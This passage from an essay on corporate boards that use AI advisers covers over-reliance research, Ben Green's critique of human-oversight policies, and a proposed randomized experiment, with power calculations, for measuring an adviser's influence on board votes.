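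According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who answered it missed fewer errors than people who considered a changed step, but the results were largely null, since no prompt produced a significant improvement over the control group. After further adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered the question about assumptions gave less accurate feedback than the control group. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work by Buçinca and others in which such prompts did reduce over-reliance, though the most effective ones annoyed people.

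The experiment is only indirect evidence about the rule for boards, because it tested questions about a plan rather than a duty to justify a vote. A director who hasn't thought about the advice can also easily fake a written reason by repeating the adviser's first paragraph or asking a chatbot for a justification. The chair can make this harder by asking directors to explain their reasons aloud.

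### Meeting without the adviser

A board can switch the system off for part of the meeting, much as companies ask human observers to leave the room. This stops the system from interrupting the discussion or answering directors' questions, but it cannot undo the effect of a system-written summary that everyone read the evening before. Discussion without the system is more useful if it takes place before directors see the system's advice.

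A Dutch chair in INSEAD Knowledge's research asked Claude to re-examine four conclusions her board had already reached. It confirmed three, and the board debated the fourth in more depth. Consulting the model afterwards prevents it from influencing the board's first judgement but still gives the board a second opinion. A Finnish chair did the same with the results of a strategy retreat, and ChatGPT's recommendations matched the board's. The match made the directors more confident, although the model might have favoured the same fashionable strategies.

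A board that meets without the adviser loses whatever the adviser would have noticed. Jørgensen expects directors to find it increasingly hard to justify overlooking a risk that an AI tool could reasonably have identified. A board that excludes the adviser from its meetings may therefore prefer to consult it before the final vote, even if the directors have already made up their minds.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

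All these procedures assume that people can judge an AI system's advice under the right conditions. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which reviews 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by blaming the person in charge.

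One practical reason is that overseers have many cases and little time, a point Green repeated in a newspaper comment summarised in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Court staff, for example, typically spend about four minutes on a case, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The policies have spread regardless. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in recent American proposals for AI in government and argues that it needs much closer scrutiny.

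The court and child-welfare studies are a partial reply, because the judges and hotline staff did not approve everything a machine suggested. But overseers also have to reject the right recommendations, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied failed to do so.

A board can also postpone a decision, demand more evidence, or stop using the system, options that a clerk with a queue of cases lacks. These options help only if directors use them, and a board that deals with most items without meeting, as Samruk-Kazyna's does, has fewer chances to do so.

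Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and then get public approval before adopting the algorithm. He does not propose removing people from decisions. A company has no equivalent of public approval, but its board could still ask for evidence that the company's procedures work.

### An experiment for boards

A board could collect some of that evidence itself:

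1. The AI system produces a recommendation on every suitable item, and the company secretary stores it unread.
2. Each director records a provisional vote.
3. A random draw determines whether the directors see the recommendation.
4. The board discusses the item and votes, and the secretary records the final votes.
5. After a year, the secretary compares the agreement rate on items where directors saw the recommendation with the rate on items where they did not.

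Withholding advice is unsuitable for urgent matters and safety warnings, because it could do serious harm. Comparing the provisional votes with the final ones also shows which directors changed their minds. INSEAD Knowledge reports that IHC's minutes formally include Aiden Insight's contributions, so IHC already has part of the necessary record.

Suppose a board deals with 79 items a year, like Samruk-Kazyna's, and 40 are suitable. Directors see the recommendation on 20 of them, and the outcome matches it on 18 (90%). On the other 20, the outcome matches the hidden recommendation on 14 (70%). The estimated influence is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

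√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.122

or about 12 points. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −4 to 44 points. After a year of careful record-keeping, the board could not rule out that the adviser had no influence, or that it changed more than 40% of outcomes.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 20 points, the board would need about 59 items in each group, which would take three years. In the seven-director model, an adviser with as much influence as a vote raised the agreement rate by only 7 points, from 72% to 79%. To detect that difference, the board would need almost 600 items in each group, which would take about 29 years.

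Counting directors' individual votes helps less than it might seem. Seven directors cast 280 votes on 40 items, but directors who discuss an item tend to vote alike. If the correlation between their votes on the same item is 0.5, the 280 votes contain as much information as

280 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 70

independent ones. Pooling boards would help more. Thirty boards with 40 suitable items each would produce 1,200 in a year. Competing companies are unlikely to share such records, but the UAE's government has one system advising all its federal entities and could compare their decisions.

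Directors may also change their habits during the experiment. If they read board papers less carefully because they usually get a recommendation, their decisions without one no longer show what they would have done if the company had never bought the system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising decision by decision gives biased estimates when people adapt in this way. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with the problem. An earlier test on the Dane County bail data found no sign that one decision affected the next, but the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

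Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising people instead. Some always receive the advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Researchers can then also see whether people decide worse after losing a system they are used to. This design suits court staff who review cases individually. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* had participants review cases individually, with those who received AI recommendations in a separate room from those who did not. Directors on the same board talk to each other, so researchers would have to randomise whole boards.

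Withholding some advice can increase the influence of the advice that is given. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, told some participants that an AI system would advise them on only some of their personal finance decisions, then withheld its advice at random. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they received than similar people whom the system advised every time. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. Directors probably belong to the confident group, so an experiment that withholds advice from them could make the adviser look more influential than it would be in normal use.

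Recording provisional votes may itself reduce deference, which could make the adviser look less influential. If the same system wrote the board papers, hiding its recommendation would not measure the influence of those papers. The board would need a second experiment in which a person, or another supplier's system, prepared some of them.

### Professional guidance

Current guidance for boards focuses more on using AI responsibly than on measuring its influence. Jørgensen recommends that boards learn enough about AI to oversee its risks and opportunities, and reconsider which skills they need among their directors. She also cites Deloitte's finding that most companies still lack AI policies written for their boards.

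INSEAD Knowledge suggests that directors start by using the same language model for a few meetings, write their own prompts and then compare experiences. This is a sensible way to learn, but it also means that the same model's errors can affect all the directors. A board could keep most of the benefit by having them switch to different models once they have learned to use one.

CGI, the professional body for company secretaries in the UK and Ireland, published *Digital Boardroom Governance* on 9 November 2026. It covers recordings, transcripts, AI meeting tools and legal privilege, starting from the position that new technology does not change directors' duties. It also raises the question of which record is authoritative when a transcript and the approved minutes differ.

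Suppose a log of provisional votes shows that a director opposed an acquisition, read the AI system's recommendation and then voted in favour. That entry helps the board measure the system's influence, but it could also help a shareholder who sues the director if the acquisition fails. Directors who expect this may record the initial view that is easiest to defend instead of the one they hold. Before anyone records a vote, the board should therefore take legal advice on who can see the log and how long to keep it.
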